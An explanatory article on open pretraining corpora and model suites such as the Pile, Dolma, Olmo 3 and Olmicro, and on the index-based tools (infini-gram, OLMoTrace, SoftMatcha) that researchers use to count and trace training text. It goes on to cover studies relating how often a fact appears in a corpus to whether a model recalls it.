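# Open pretraining corpora as instruments for AI safety research

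## Open training corpora and the models trained on them

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Most of its knowledge comes from its corpus, the text its developers train it on. Recent corpora contain trillions of words, mostly from web pages, but also from code, scientific papers, books and encyclopedias. The developers of the most capable models don't disclose what their corpora contain. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, noted that makers of proprietary models often withhold even the size of the corpus, and that Meta described Llama 2's training data only vaguely, although anyone could download the model.

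A few organizations publish the text their models are trained on, including the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the research group EleutherAI and a consortium of Swiss universities. This lets outsiders check claims they would otherwise have to take on the developer's word. Ai2 says its open releases have helped independent researchers find unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human-written text in model output.

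Four questions draw safety researchers to this material, and search indexes that count a phrase across trillions of words in seconds have made them practical to ask:

- Does the number of times a fact appears in the corpus explain whether a model can recall it?
- How much of its training text does a model reproduce, and when?
- Where does hazardous knowledge come from, meaning knowledge that could materially help someone cause serious harm?
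- Are test scores inflated because the test questions were sitting in the corpus?

### Tokens, stages and checkpoints

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and developers report the size of a corpus in tokens. In Dolma, an English corpus that Ai2 published in 2024, 2.3 trillion words come to about 3.1 trillion tokens, or roughly four tokens for every three words. The ratio depends on the tokenizer, so token counts from different papers are not exactly comparable. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) measured the Pile, an older corpus, at 334 billion tokens; Soldaini and colleagues list it at 387 billion.

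Ai2 trained Olmo 3, a model family released in November 2025, in the usual sequence of stages (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token across as much as 5.9 trillion tokens of bulk text. Mid-training used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. The team then used a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to train the model to handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The team trained it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the base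 stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

The stages of training are less distinct than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and written-out reasoning into the mid-training mix to prepare the model for post-training, so a researcher who searches only the pretraining text for the origin of a behaviour could miss it. For pretraining, they published both a pool of about 9 trillion cleaned tokens and the mix of about 6 trillion that the model trained on. A mix may repeat some documents and leave out others, so how often a text appears in the pool may not match how often the model saw it.

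A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved partway through. Researchers can compare checkpoints to find out when a model learned something. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 of them for each Pythia model: one before training began, ten at doubling intervals over the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Because the order of each model's training data is known, researchers can also reconstruct exactly which text the model was trained on between two checkpoints.

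Few other suites have checkpoints as closely spaced at the start of training as Pythia's. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which tracks how a model's output layer develops, needed many checkpoints around step 1,000. That ruled out Olmo 3, which has no pretraining checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000, and SmolLM3, whose checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart. The study used Pythia instead, with the older OLMo 2 as a cross-check. However, Pythia has only one training stage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) followed Olmo 3 through all three stages of its base training, from step 0 to the final model.

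### Open weights, open data, open pipeline

People call a model "open" for different reasons. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can publish. Open weights let anyone run and alter the model. Open data means the developer publishes the text used at every stage of training, including any text that another model generated. An open pipeline includes everything else needed to understand how the model was made, at a minimum the code and documentation for data processing, training and evaluation.

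In principle these combine freely. In practice, as of October 2026, Zingg and colleagues find examples of only some combinations:

- **All three closed:** Anthropic's Claude models.
- **Open weights only:** DeepSeek V4.
- **Open weights and pipeline, closed data:** ALIA, from Spain.
- **Open weights and data, closed pipeline:** Zyphra's Zamba2.
- **All three open:** Apertus 1.5, from Switzerland, and Ai2's Olmo series.

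No developer of a notable model appears to have published its training data or pipeline while keeping the weights closed. For research on training text, the important distinction is whether the data is public. An open-data model is one whose weights and all or nearly all of its training data are public. A closed-data model is one whose training data is not public, even if anyone can download the weights. DeepSeek V4 and Claude are therefore both closed-data models.

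"Nearly all" hides some trouble. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA with 550 billion parameters (the individual weights), of which about 55 billion are active for any one token. That makes it far larger than any of the models that corpus studies normally use. NVIDIA published a good deal of data with it, including 173 billion tokens of recent code from GitHub, synthetic legal text and a collection of post-training datasets. But Zingg and colleagues, who count the Nemotron 3 family as fully transparent, add that NVIDIA withholds some of the training data because it lacks the right to redistribute it. A researcher who finds a dangerous protocol in the published part has found something real. One who finds nothing has learned much less, since the protocol may be in the part that NVIDIA kept back. (SmolLM3, from the company Hugging Face, has the same gap on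 a smaller scale.)

Other developers publish lists of web addresses instead of the documents. Zingg and colleagues accept such a list as open data if it specifies the sources and their proportions well enough to rebuild most of the corpus, but they consider it weaker than publishing the documents because pages change and disappear. The books portion of RedPajama, an open corpus from 2023, is already gone.

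Even with a complete release, outsiders cannot confirm that a given set of weights came from a given corpus. Retraining a large model is too expensive for almost everyone, and two runs on identical data do not normally produce identical weights. Zingg and colleagues worry mainly about a dishonest developer who hides something in the model. In a study of recall or test scores, the more likely problem is that the published files unintentionally differ from the ones the developer used.

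### The corpora that most studies use

The oldest pair still in wide use is the Pile and Pythia, both from EleutherAI. *The Pile* (2021) introduced 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, with web pages making up only about 18 percent of the final mix. Biderman and colleagues then trained Pythia models of eight sizes on it, and trained the same eight sizes on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed, so researchers can compare the two sets to see how repeated text affects a model.

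How often a text appears in the Pile can differ from how often a Pythia model was trained on it. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens. The full Pile is larger than that, so the standard models were not trained on all of it. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times. Biderman and colleagues urge anyone studying the effect of the data to use their loading tools, which replay what each model received, instead of counting in the corpus as a whole.

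Dolma is about nine times the size of the Pile, and much closer to what commercial developers are thought to use. Soldaini and colleagues deliberately followed known recipes and kept to English so that findings from Dolma would be more likely to apply to models "developed behind closed doors". About four fifths of Dolma's tokens come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team started with some 200 TB of raw text and kept about 11 TB. They used classifiers to remove hateful and sexually explicit sentences from the web pages, filtered out personal information, and left out Books3, a collection of books at the centre of copyright cases. A search of Dolma for harmful text therefore covers only what remained after this filtering.

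Ai2 trained its first OLMo model on Dolma. *OLMo* (2024) came with the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs. Interconnects, the newsletter of Ai2 researcher Nathan Lambert, put the training run at about 2.5 trillion tokens. Ai2's *OLMo 2* scaled up to 32 billion parameters and used new data mixes. Olmo 3 uses Dolma 3, which adds a large collection of scientific PDFs converted to plain text. Ai2's launch announcement, *Olmo 3*, argued for publishing the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint and dataset, so that people could trace a model's reasoning back to the data behind it. Ai2 released the improved Olmo 3.1 Think in December 2025 after further reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter model, so the published record of pretraining covers it too.

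Copyright is a risk for all of these corpora. The Pile has received takedown notices, and the licence on a corpus such as Dolma covers the collection, not the individual documents in it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8 TB corpus meant to avoid this problem by using only text that is in the public domain or under an open licence. It excludes sources whose licensing the team could not trust, as well as text written by language models. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it, both called Comma, perform about as well as Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size and similar training compute. Because the corpus would be hard to force offline, it is very useful for research that others need to repeat. However, it relies heavily on patents, court opinions, parliamentary debates and government documents, and includes only a small amount of ordinary web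 text, so Dolma would be better for studying what models pick up from forums or news sites.

The Swiss project Apertus addressed the same legal concern differently. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained on web text in 1,811 languages but excluded sites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies of those sites made years earlier. About 40 percent of the data is not in English. They publish scripts to reproduce the training data and test sets for research on memorization and data poisoning (planting harmful text in a corpus).

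Apertus was also trained with a variant of the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model cannot easily memorize long passages word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this suppressed verbatim recall even of passages that the model was trained on 128 times. A finding that Apertus rarely recites its training text is therefore weak evidence about models trained with the standard objective, though it is a useful comparison.

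The table compares these pairs and Olmicro, which came out on 30 November 2026. M, B and T stand for million, billion and trillion.

| Corpus | Models | Parameters | Training tokens per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (334B tokens; 207B deduplicated) | Pythia (2023) | 70M to 12B | about 300B |
| Dolma (3.1T tokens) | OLMo (2024) | up to 7B | about 2.5T |
| OLMo 2 mixes | OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | up to 5T; up to 6T for 32B |
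| Dolma 3 Mix (about 6T tokens) | Olmo 3 (2025) | 7B, 32B | up to 5.9T in pretraining |
| Common Pile v0.1 (8 TB of text) | Comma v0.1 (2025) | 7B | 1T or 2T |
| Apertus corpus (1,811 languages) | Apertus (2025) | 8B, 70B | 15T |
| Olmicro corpus (about 6T tokens) | Olmicro (2026) | 275M to 2.7B | 423B to 5.07T in pretraining |

### Olmicro

Most of the models in the table are too big for a university group to retrain with one thing changed, and the exception, Pythia, is old. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents a replacement for Pythia. The suite has models of five sizes (275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B and 2.7B parameters), all trained with the same recipe, and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. Ai2 also released the training data, code and evaluation results.

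One argument against Pythia is that its models are not capable enough. The largest scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, so researchers have little capability to trace back to the data. *Olmicro* (2026), a summary of the technical report on the Korean PyTorch forum, adds that this model solves under 5 percent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test. It also notes that Pythia models accept only 2,048 tokens of input, use a standard transformer architecture, and went through only pretraining, so researchers cannot use them to study mid-training.

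Newer small models score higher on tests but are poorly suited to this kind of work. Most are released only as final weights. The small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models were trained in part on the outputs of larger models, so it is hard to separate the larger models' influence from that of the training text. Strong open-data families such as Olmo 3 and Apertus start at 7 or 8 billion parameters, which makes pretraining experiments expensive.

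Olmicro goes through pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of mid-training and another 100 billion to extend its input length to 64,000 tokens. Olmo 3 runs its stages as one continuous process, but Olmicro's training lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to zero at the end of each stage and starts the next one fresh from the weights. A researcher can therefore take any pretraining checkpoint, try a different mid-training mix on it, and compare the result with Ai2's own. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight NVIDIA B300 processors, and the largest takes about a week on sixteen of them. By Ai2's measurements, the 2.7B model roughly matches SmolLM3 3B on a broad set of tests, with less than half the training tokens. Ai2 also experimented with post-training but released only the base models, so researchers studying how assistants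 come to behave as they do still need Olmo 3.

Pythia still has some advantages over Olmicro. It goes up to 12 billion parameters, has closely spaced checkpoints from the first few hundred training steps, and has an architecture closer to that of most models people have studied. Four fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent, meaning they carry forward a running summary of the text instead of accessing each earlier token directly. Ai2 took the idea from Olmo Hybrid, which it released in March 2026 and which outperformed Olmo 3 7B in a controlled comparison (Ai2, 2026). Olmicro users would have to check whether recurrent layers memorize text in the same way as a standard transformer.

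For research that counts occurrences in a corpus, the bigger difference between the two suites is how the amount of training data changes with model size. Every Pythia model was trained on the same number of tokens, while Olmicro uses 2,000 pretraining tokens per parameter (excluding parameters that only encode the vocabulary), so its larger models were trained on more data. If a fact appears a thousand times in the corpus of about 6 trillion tokens, and Ai2 sampled evenly, it appeared about 70 times in the smallest model's training data and about 850 times in the largest's. Anyone who compares the two models without accounting for this would attribute to size a difference that may be due to repetition.

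## How a corpus of trillions of tokens is searched and counted

Dolma contains about 11 TB of text. A program that reads one gigabyte per second would need three hours to read it once, and a study of what models recall may need counts for thousands of names. Search engines avoid rereading the corpus for each search by reading it once in advance and building an index, a data structure for looking up where a phrase occurs.

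The simplest index would be a table of every phrase and its count. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) estimates that such a table would take up 28 TB for the five-token phrases in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The table grows so fast with phrase length that earlier projects usually stopped at five tokens and kept only the frequent phrases. Five tokens is too short for most safety questions, since a test question or a passage from a laboratory protocol runs to dozens of tokens. The paper's search engine, infini-gram, counts phrases of any length without a table.

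### The suffix array

A suffix of a text is everything from some position to the end. Infini-gram sorts all the suffixes of a corpus, much as a dictionary sorts words, and records the position where each one starts. The resulting list of positions is a suffix array. For a corpus of five tokens, "a b a b c", the sorted suffixes are:

| Entry | Starts at token | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a b a b c |
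| 2 | 3 | a b c |
| 3 | 2 | b a b c |
| 4 | 4 | b c |
| 5 | 5 | c |

Wherever "a b" occurs in the corpus, a suffix starts with it, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. Here the suffixes starting with "a b" are entries 1 and 2, so the count is 2. The engine finds the first and last matching entries and computes the count from their positions, so it never has to look at the entries in between, however many there are. The middle column also gives the locations of the phrase, tokens 1 and 3, without another search.

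To find the first matching entry, the engine uses binary search. It checks whether the phrase would come before or after the middle entry in the list, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats with the other half. A list of 5 trillion entries takes about 42 steps, because log₂(5 × 10¹²) ≈ 42.2. Finding the last matching entry takes about 42 more, and the two searches can run at the same time. Doubling the corpus adds one step to each search.

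Liu and colleagues counted phrases in RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, in under 20 milliseconds on average. Counting a phrase of 1,000 tokens took no longer than counting one of five, since nearly all the time is spent fetching data from disk. The index uses 7 bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the suffix array. The RedPajama index took up about 10 TB, and one machine with 128 processor cores built it in two days.

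Sorting requires the text to be in memory, so a large corpus has to be split into pieces, each with its own suffix array. The engine searches the pieces in parallel and adds up the counts. Separate corpora can be combined in the same way, which is how Liu and colleagues reached 5 trillion tokens with Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4 (a web corpus from 2020). A team that removes documents from a corpus can index just those documents and subtract their counts from the old totals.

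Anyone can query the public indexes over the internet. Infini-gram's documentation page, *API Endpoint*, lists indexes of the Pile, C4, RedPajama, a later version of Dolma and the training data of OLMo 2, but not of Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) built their own index of Dolma 3 for *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*. The corpus is free, but the index takes up 52 TB and required 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time.

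### Making the index smaller

A newer engine, infini-gram mini, uses an FM-index, which compresses the text and indexes it at the same time. The index stores the character just before each suffix instead of a position for every suffix.

The same example shows how this works, with tokens in place of characters. In sorted order, the five suffixes are preceded by nothing (the start of the text), b, a, a and b. To count "a b", the engine starts with the last item in the query, b. Entries 3 and 4 are the suffixes that start with b, and an a comes before each of them, so "a b" occurs twice. For a longer query, the engine repeats this step for each further item, working from right to left.

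The stored characters are the corpus in a different order. The engine can reconstruct the original text from them, so it doesn't need a separate copy. The new order also tends to put identical characters next to each other, which makes them easy to compress. Infini-gram mini stores only a sample of the positions and computes the rest as needed.

A finished infini-gram mini index is about 0.44 times the size of the corpus. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) found in *SoftMatcha 2* that an index of FineWeb-Edu, a 6.7 TB web corpus, took up 9.9 TB with the original infini-gram. With infini-gram mini, it would take about 3 TB. The smaller size makes it practical to index raw web crawls as well as finished training corpora. The public indexes on infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* page include seven monthly releases of Common Crawl from 2025, each with 8 to 10.5 TB of text. The engine's developers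 used it to look for test questions in web text.

Infini-gram mini has a smaller index than infini-gram but retrieves text more slowly. Infini-gram can copy a document straight from disk, while infini-gram mini has to rebuild it one character at a time, with reads scattered across the disk. A passage of 3,000 characters takes about 1.9 seconds to rebuild from the Pile and 4.5 seconds from DCLM-baseline, a web corpus of 16.7 TB. Counting also slows down as the query gets longer, and a string of 1,000 characters takes about 25 seconds to count in DCLM-baseline.

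Infini-gram mini also has no practical way to search for two strings that occur together. Checking whether two matches are close to each other requires their positions in the text, and the engine stores only a sample of those positions. Computing the rest for millions of matches would take far too long, so infini-gram mini accepts only one string per query. A researcher can use it to count occurrences of a virus's name, but not passages that mention the virus alongside a laboratory technique.

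### Inverted indexes and searches that tolerate rewording

An earlier project by Elazar and colleagues, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), instead used Elasticsearch, a popular search program built on an inverted index. An inverted index consists of a vocabulary of all the distinct words in the text and, for each word, a list of the positions where it occurs (*String algorithms and data structures*, 2008). For "a b a b c", the lists are a: 1, 3; b: 2, 4; c: 5. To find "a b", the program looks for positions in the list for "a" that are one less than a position in the list for "b", and finds 1 and 3.

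To find a phrase made of common words, an inverted index may have to compare lists with billions of entries. Yoneda and colleagues note that this work grows in proportion to the corpus, whereas a suffix array needs only one more step each time the corpus doubles. But an inverted index is good at combining terms. *What's In My Big Data?* can find documents that contain two given words, however far apart they are. It also counts the documents that mention a term, while infini-gram counts every occurrence, so a page that repeats a slogan fifty times adds one to the first count and fifty to the second. The document count is the better measure of how widely an idea has spread, and infini-gram's count is closer to how often a model trained on the phrase.

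An inverted index can also be adapted to match similar words. *SoftMatcha* (2025) merges the position lists of words with related meanings, so a search for one also finds the others. A suffix array has no such lists and matches only exact sequences. Finding similar wording with one requires looking up every variant of the query separately, and the number of variants multiplies with each word in the query.

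SoftMatcha 2 makes this workable by building the variants one word at a time. Given "olympics gold medal", it lists words and short phrases similar to "olympics" and drops any that the corpus doesn't contain. It then extends the rest with words similar to "gold", drops the combinations that don't occur, and does the same for "medal". Most combinations of words never occur, so the list stays short. The program also allows for extra or missing words, and penalizes a missing "the" less than a missing noun. On FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, 95 percent of searches finished within 0.28 seconds.

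The search compares meanings word by word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It also ranks "olympics silver medalist" as a close match for "olympics gold medalist", so someone counting mentions of gold medallists would have to remove the wrong variants by hand before adding up the totals.

| Search tool | Index | Size of index compared with text | What it matches | Terms found together |
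|---|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | suffix array | about 1.5 times | exact token sequences | yes, up to 1,000 tokens apart |
| infini-gram mini | FM-index | 0.44 times | exact character strings | no |
| *What's In My Big Data?* | inverted index | about 2 times | words and phrases, counted by document | yes, anywhere in a document |
| SoftMatcha 2 | suffix array with word meanings | about 3.2 times, including the text | exact and similar phrases | no, one phrase per search |

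### Tracing a model's output with OLMoTrace

All of these tools need a researcher to decide what to look for. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, started from the model's answer instead. Their system takes a response from an OLMo model and highlights the parts that appear word for word in the model's training data, with links to the documents. It runs on Ai2's public chat site and, for OLMo 2 32B, searches 3.2 billion documents from all three stages of training. It works in five steps:

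1. It finds every maximal matching span, meaning a stretch of the response that occurs verbatim in the training data and isn't part of a longer stretch that also does. A span may not run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
2. It keeps the rarest spans, one for every 20 tokens of the response. To score a span, it multiplies together the frequencies of the individual tokens, so long spans and spans with unusual words come out rarest.
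3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each span. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges spans that overlap into a single highlight, and merges excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the user's prompt and the model's response together.

The first step takes by far the most computation. A response of 450 tokens has about 100,000 possible spans, and looking up each one would be much too slow. Because the suffix array is sorted, Liu and colleagues need only one search for each starting position. Suppose the response contains "a b b" and the corpus is "a b a b c" again. The phrase isn't in the corpus, so the binary search ends where it would have been, between the suffixes "a b a b c" and "a b c". No other suffix can share a longer beginning with the phrase than these two neighbours. Both start with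 "a b", so the longest match is two tokens.

Each token of the response requires about 960 disk reads, because the search takes 40 steps of two reads each in each of the index's 12 pieces. The disks that Ai2 uses can perform 80,000 reads per second, so they can complete the reads for a 100-token response in 1.2 seconds. In a test on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens, finding the spans and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

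In the second step, Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans. Keeping the rarest spans instead raised the average relevance of the top five documents from 1.37 to 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 3, as scored by GPT-4o. With all their adjustments, GPT-4o judged the first document relevant in 63 percent of conversations. In the rest, the first document contained the matching words but was too general or about something else.

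### Why a match does not show a cause

Liu and colleagues warn that a document retrieved by OLMoTrace should not be taken as having caused the model's output, or as evidence that the output is true. They chose to search for verbatim overlap because methods that estimate influence directly required too much computation for trillions of tokens, and they assumed that documents with the same wording as the output were likely to have influenced it.

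An example from the OLMoTrace paper shows why a match does not prove memorization. An OLMo model correctly solved a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one line of the working in the post-training data. The line calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210. The model may have memorized it, but a model that had learned the general method from other examples would write the same line, and OLMoTrace would highlight it too.

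Some matches are coincidental. Barmina and colleagues collected human-written sentences that did not occur in full in the training data. These sentences still shared a run of 6.5 to 8 tokens with the corpus on average, and in one case 49. Because no model had written them, the overlap could not have come from training.

Duplicates also make it hard to tell which documents influenced the model. If a sentence occurs in 10,000 documents, the ten that OLMoTrace picks are no more responsible for the output than the other 9,990, and removing any one of them would probably have changed nothing. A document that explained the same idea in other words might have had more influence, but a verbatim search can't find it. To show that a document mattered, researchers would have to retrain the model without it and compare the results, or at least estimate the difference. A match by itself is good evidence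 only that the text was available for the model to learn from. If the matching passage is long and unusual, such as a page of a novel, coincidence is hard to believe and copying is the likely explanation.

OLMoTrace is designed for a person examining one response at a time. Barmina and colleagues wrote SimpleTrace, which applies nearly the same procedure to thousands of responses at once, and used it to measure how much training text models reproduce with and without a prompt designed to elicit it. On their Dolma 3 index, SimpleTrace traced 64 passages in 7.4 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for a version of OLMoTrace they rebuilt from its published description because they found that only part of its code was public.

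SimpleTrace also corrects a flaw in how OLMoTrace merges spans. Suppose a response contains "w x y z", one document contains "w x y" and another contains "x y z". OLMoTrace highlights all four tokens as one span, although no document contains the full sequence. SimpleTrace merges two spans only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus. In a check with 360 passages from the three corpora used, it found every passage and retrieved the original document for 357. The other three passages each occurred in more than ten documents, and the sample of retrieved documents did not include the original.

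SimpleTrace also lets a match run past the end of a sentence, to avoid splitting code and lists. That choice accounts for 88 percent of the tokens that SimpleTrace highlighted and OLMoTrace did not. A claim that some percentage of a model's output "matches the training data" therefore means little without the matching rules.

### How counts mislead

An exact-match count is the number of times a precise string occurs in a particular index. Researchers usually want to know something broader, such as how often a fact appeared during a model's training.

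The most common problem is that small differences in form make a search miss copies of a text. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) used infini-gram to count sentences from famous novels in two training corpora and treated each count as a minimum. A copy with a curly quotation mark instead of a straight one, or with a line break in a different place, is a different string of tokens, so the engine doesn't count it. Such differences can greatly reduce a count. In FineWeb-Edu, Yoneda and colleagues found 838 occurrences of "olympics gold medalist" and 95,816 of "olympic gold medalist".

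The engines also differ in what they treat as the same string. Infini-gram matches whole tokens, so a search for "a" counts the word and not the letter. The first word of a query can also be split into tokens in more than one way, depending on what comes before it in the text, so Barmina and colleagues looked up each of their sentences both ways. Infini-gram mini avoids this problem by working with characters, but it is case-sensitive, so a headline in capitals won't match the same words in a sentence.

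Longer passages are more likely to contain a mismatch. Nik Khah took twelve passages from six novels and extended each from 6 to 40 words. Most kept the same count at every length because the corpus contained complete copies of the book. A few dropped to a tenth or less after about 25 words, where the copies began to differ in formatting, and one reached zero within ten words. A paragraph of 140 words typically returned zero, even when the book was certainly in the corpus. Very short phrases turn up by chance in unrelated text. Nik Khah settled on sentences of 10 to 16 words, which were long enough to identify one book but short enough to match despite differences between editions.

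A count of zero may also mean that the search failed. If the server is down or the query is badly formed, a careless script can record the missing answer as zero, and the study will report that the passage was absent. Nik Khah began every batch with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, and rejected the batch if their count was zero. Infini-gram returns an error message when a query fails, so a script should check for one before it reads the count.

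A search for two terms together can return a false zero even when the search engine is working correctly. By default, infini-gram counts two terms as occurring together only if they are within 100 tokens of each other. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the engine checks a random sample and estimates the total. According to the documentation, a search for "birds" and "oil" can return zero for this reason. Users can raise the limits to 1,000 tokens and 500,000 matches, and the engine labels estimated counts as approximate. A study of hazardous knowledge using the default settings could miss a long document that names a pathogen at the start and describes how to grow it several pages later.

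Some indexes leave out part of the training data. Nik Khah's counts for OLMo 2 came from an index of its pretraining corpus, which excludes the mid-training mix, so any copies there went uncounted. Infini-gram also offers indexes that cover all the stages. For OLMo 2 32B, the later stages add only about 36 billion tokens to 4.6 trillion, less than 1 percent, but a collection of mathematics problems affects a mathematics score out of proportion to its size. Even the fuller index can undercount. Liu and colleagues left out mid-training sources that were already in the pretraining data, so a document the model trained on in both stages may appear only once.

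An exact count can overstate a model's exposure if the model trained on only part of the indexed corpus, as the standard Pythia models and the smallest Olmicro model did. Nik Khah writes that an exact count can understate exposure but never overstate it, which is true of errors caused by differences in wording.

Counts from one corpus are also a poor guide to counts in another. Nik Khah counted 747 sentences in the Pile and in OLMo 2's pretraining data and found a rank correlation of only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same ordering in both and 0 no relation. Sentences from the middle of *Moby-Dick* appeared about 100 times in OLMo 2's data and about 10 times in the Pile, while a sentence from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 5 times in OLMo 2's data and 14 times in the Pile. The counts differed this much even though both corpora are mostly English and contain many copies of these books.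 Someone who used the Pile to estimate how often a particular sentence appeared in a closed-data model's training data could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

No index can reliably count mentions of a person by matching text alone. A search for "Michael Jordan" counts pages about both the basketball player and the machine learning researcher at Berkeley. If a model knows little about the researcher, the combined count will make it look as though the model failed to learn from plentiful data. The search also misses sentences that refer to him only as "Jordan" or "he". Adding a second term such as "Berkeley" removes most of the basketball pages, but also drops passages about the researcher that don't mention the university nearby.

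## Correlating how often a fact appears with whether a model recalls it

Entity linking is one way to get separate counts for people who share a name, such as Michael Jordan the basketball player and Michael Jordan the researcher. A program reads each mention in context and matches it to an entry in a database such as Wikidata. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested whether models do better on a factual question when more documents in the corpus are relevant to the answer. They ran an entity linking program over 2.1 TB of training text, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

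"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" counts the pretraining documents relevant to each quiz question and compares that count with how often models answer correctly. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest model in BLOOM, a family of open-data models, has 176 billion parameters. It answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when the corpus had about ten relevant documents, and over 55 percent when it had about 10,000. Models trained on the Pile showed the same pattern.

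Documents counted as relevant to a question often don't answer it. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, 27 percent contained something useful, and the rest contained nothing useful. Counting documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer still predicts accuracy better than counting documents about only one of them. Among questions where the two appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents about either one alone had no relation to accuracy, which suggests that general familiarity with the subject isn't enough for a model to recall the fact.

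### Retraining without the relevant documents

The correlation could have many explanations, so Kandpal and colleagues also changed the training data. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They then sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to any of them, and trained a new model on what remained. The new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the two models scored about the same, because the original model had got most of those wrong.

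The deletions removed about 30 percent of C4, and the new model trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but that doesn't separate the effect of losing those documents from the overall decline. Training a third model after deleting a random 30 percent of C4 would have separated them. Still, the slight overall decline is unlikely to explain a large drop on the most frequent facts.

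The experiment is good evidence that models learn these facts from documents that mention both entities. The correlation also seems to suggest that models learn a fact better from a thousand such documents than from a hundred. The experiment can't show this, because it deleted either all of a fact's documents or none of them.

Kandpal and colleagues also compared fact counts across five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Nik Khah found a correlation of only 0.15 between two corpora for counts of sentences from novels. The number of copies of a particular sentence depends on which editions of a book a crawler collected, while a well-known fact is common everywhere. Fact counts from an open corpus should therefore be a much better guide to a closed-data model than sentence counts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated fact counts for GPT-3 this way, by scaling up counts from a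 public corpus of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found the same trend, but put it in an appendix because of uncertainty about GPT-3's data.

### Arithmetic with common and uncommon numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, was over 20 percentage points more accurate at multiplying with 24 than with 23, which is less common in the corpus. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with either number. With two worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers in the Pile than for the least frequent tenth, by 78 points for multiplication and 17 points for addition.

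Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim. One confounder is size, since small numbers are both more common and easier to multiply. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, model the count of each integer up to 10,000 as a power of its magnitude, a relationship that makes the effects of frequency and size hard to separate. Comparing 23 with 24 mostly avoids this problem, but comparing the top and bottom tenths by frequency does not.

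The gap also depends on the task. When converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, GPT-J reached 99.6 percent accuracy with eight examples, and the gap disappeared. Frequency seems to matter most when a model hasn't learned a rule it can apply to any number.

### When the correlation appears during training

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how early in pretraining a fact's frequency starts to affect recall. The study tested checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, it counted the Dolma documents that contain both the subject and the answer, written in the language of the question.

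After about 20 billion tokens of training, how often a fact appeared was only weakly related to whether the model recalled it. By 125 billion tokens the correlation was 0.95, and at the last checkpoint tested, after 1.7 trillion tokens, it was 0.93. Accuracy in English reached about 80 percent after 209 billion tokens and barely improved after that.

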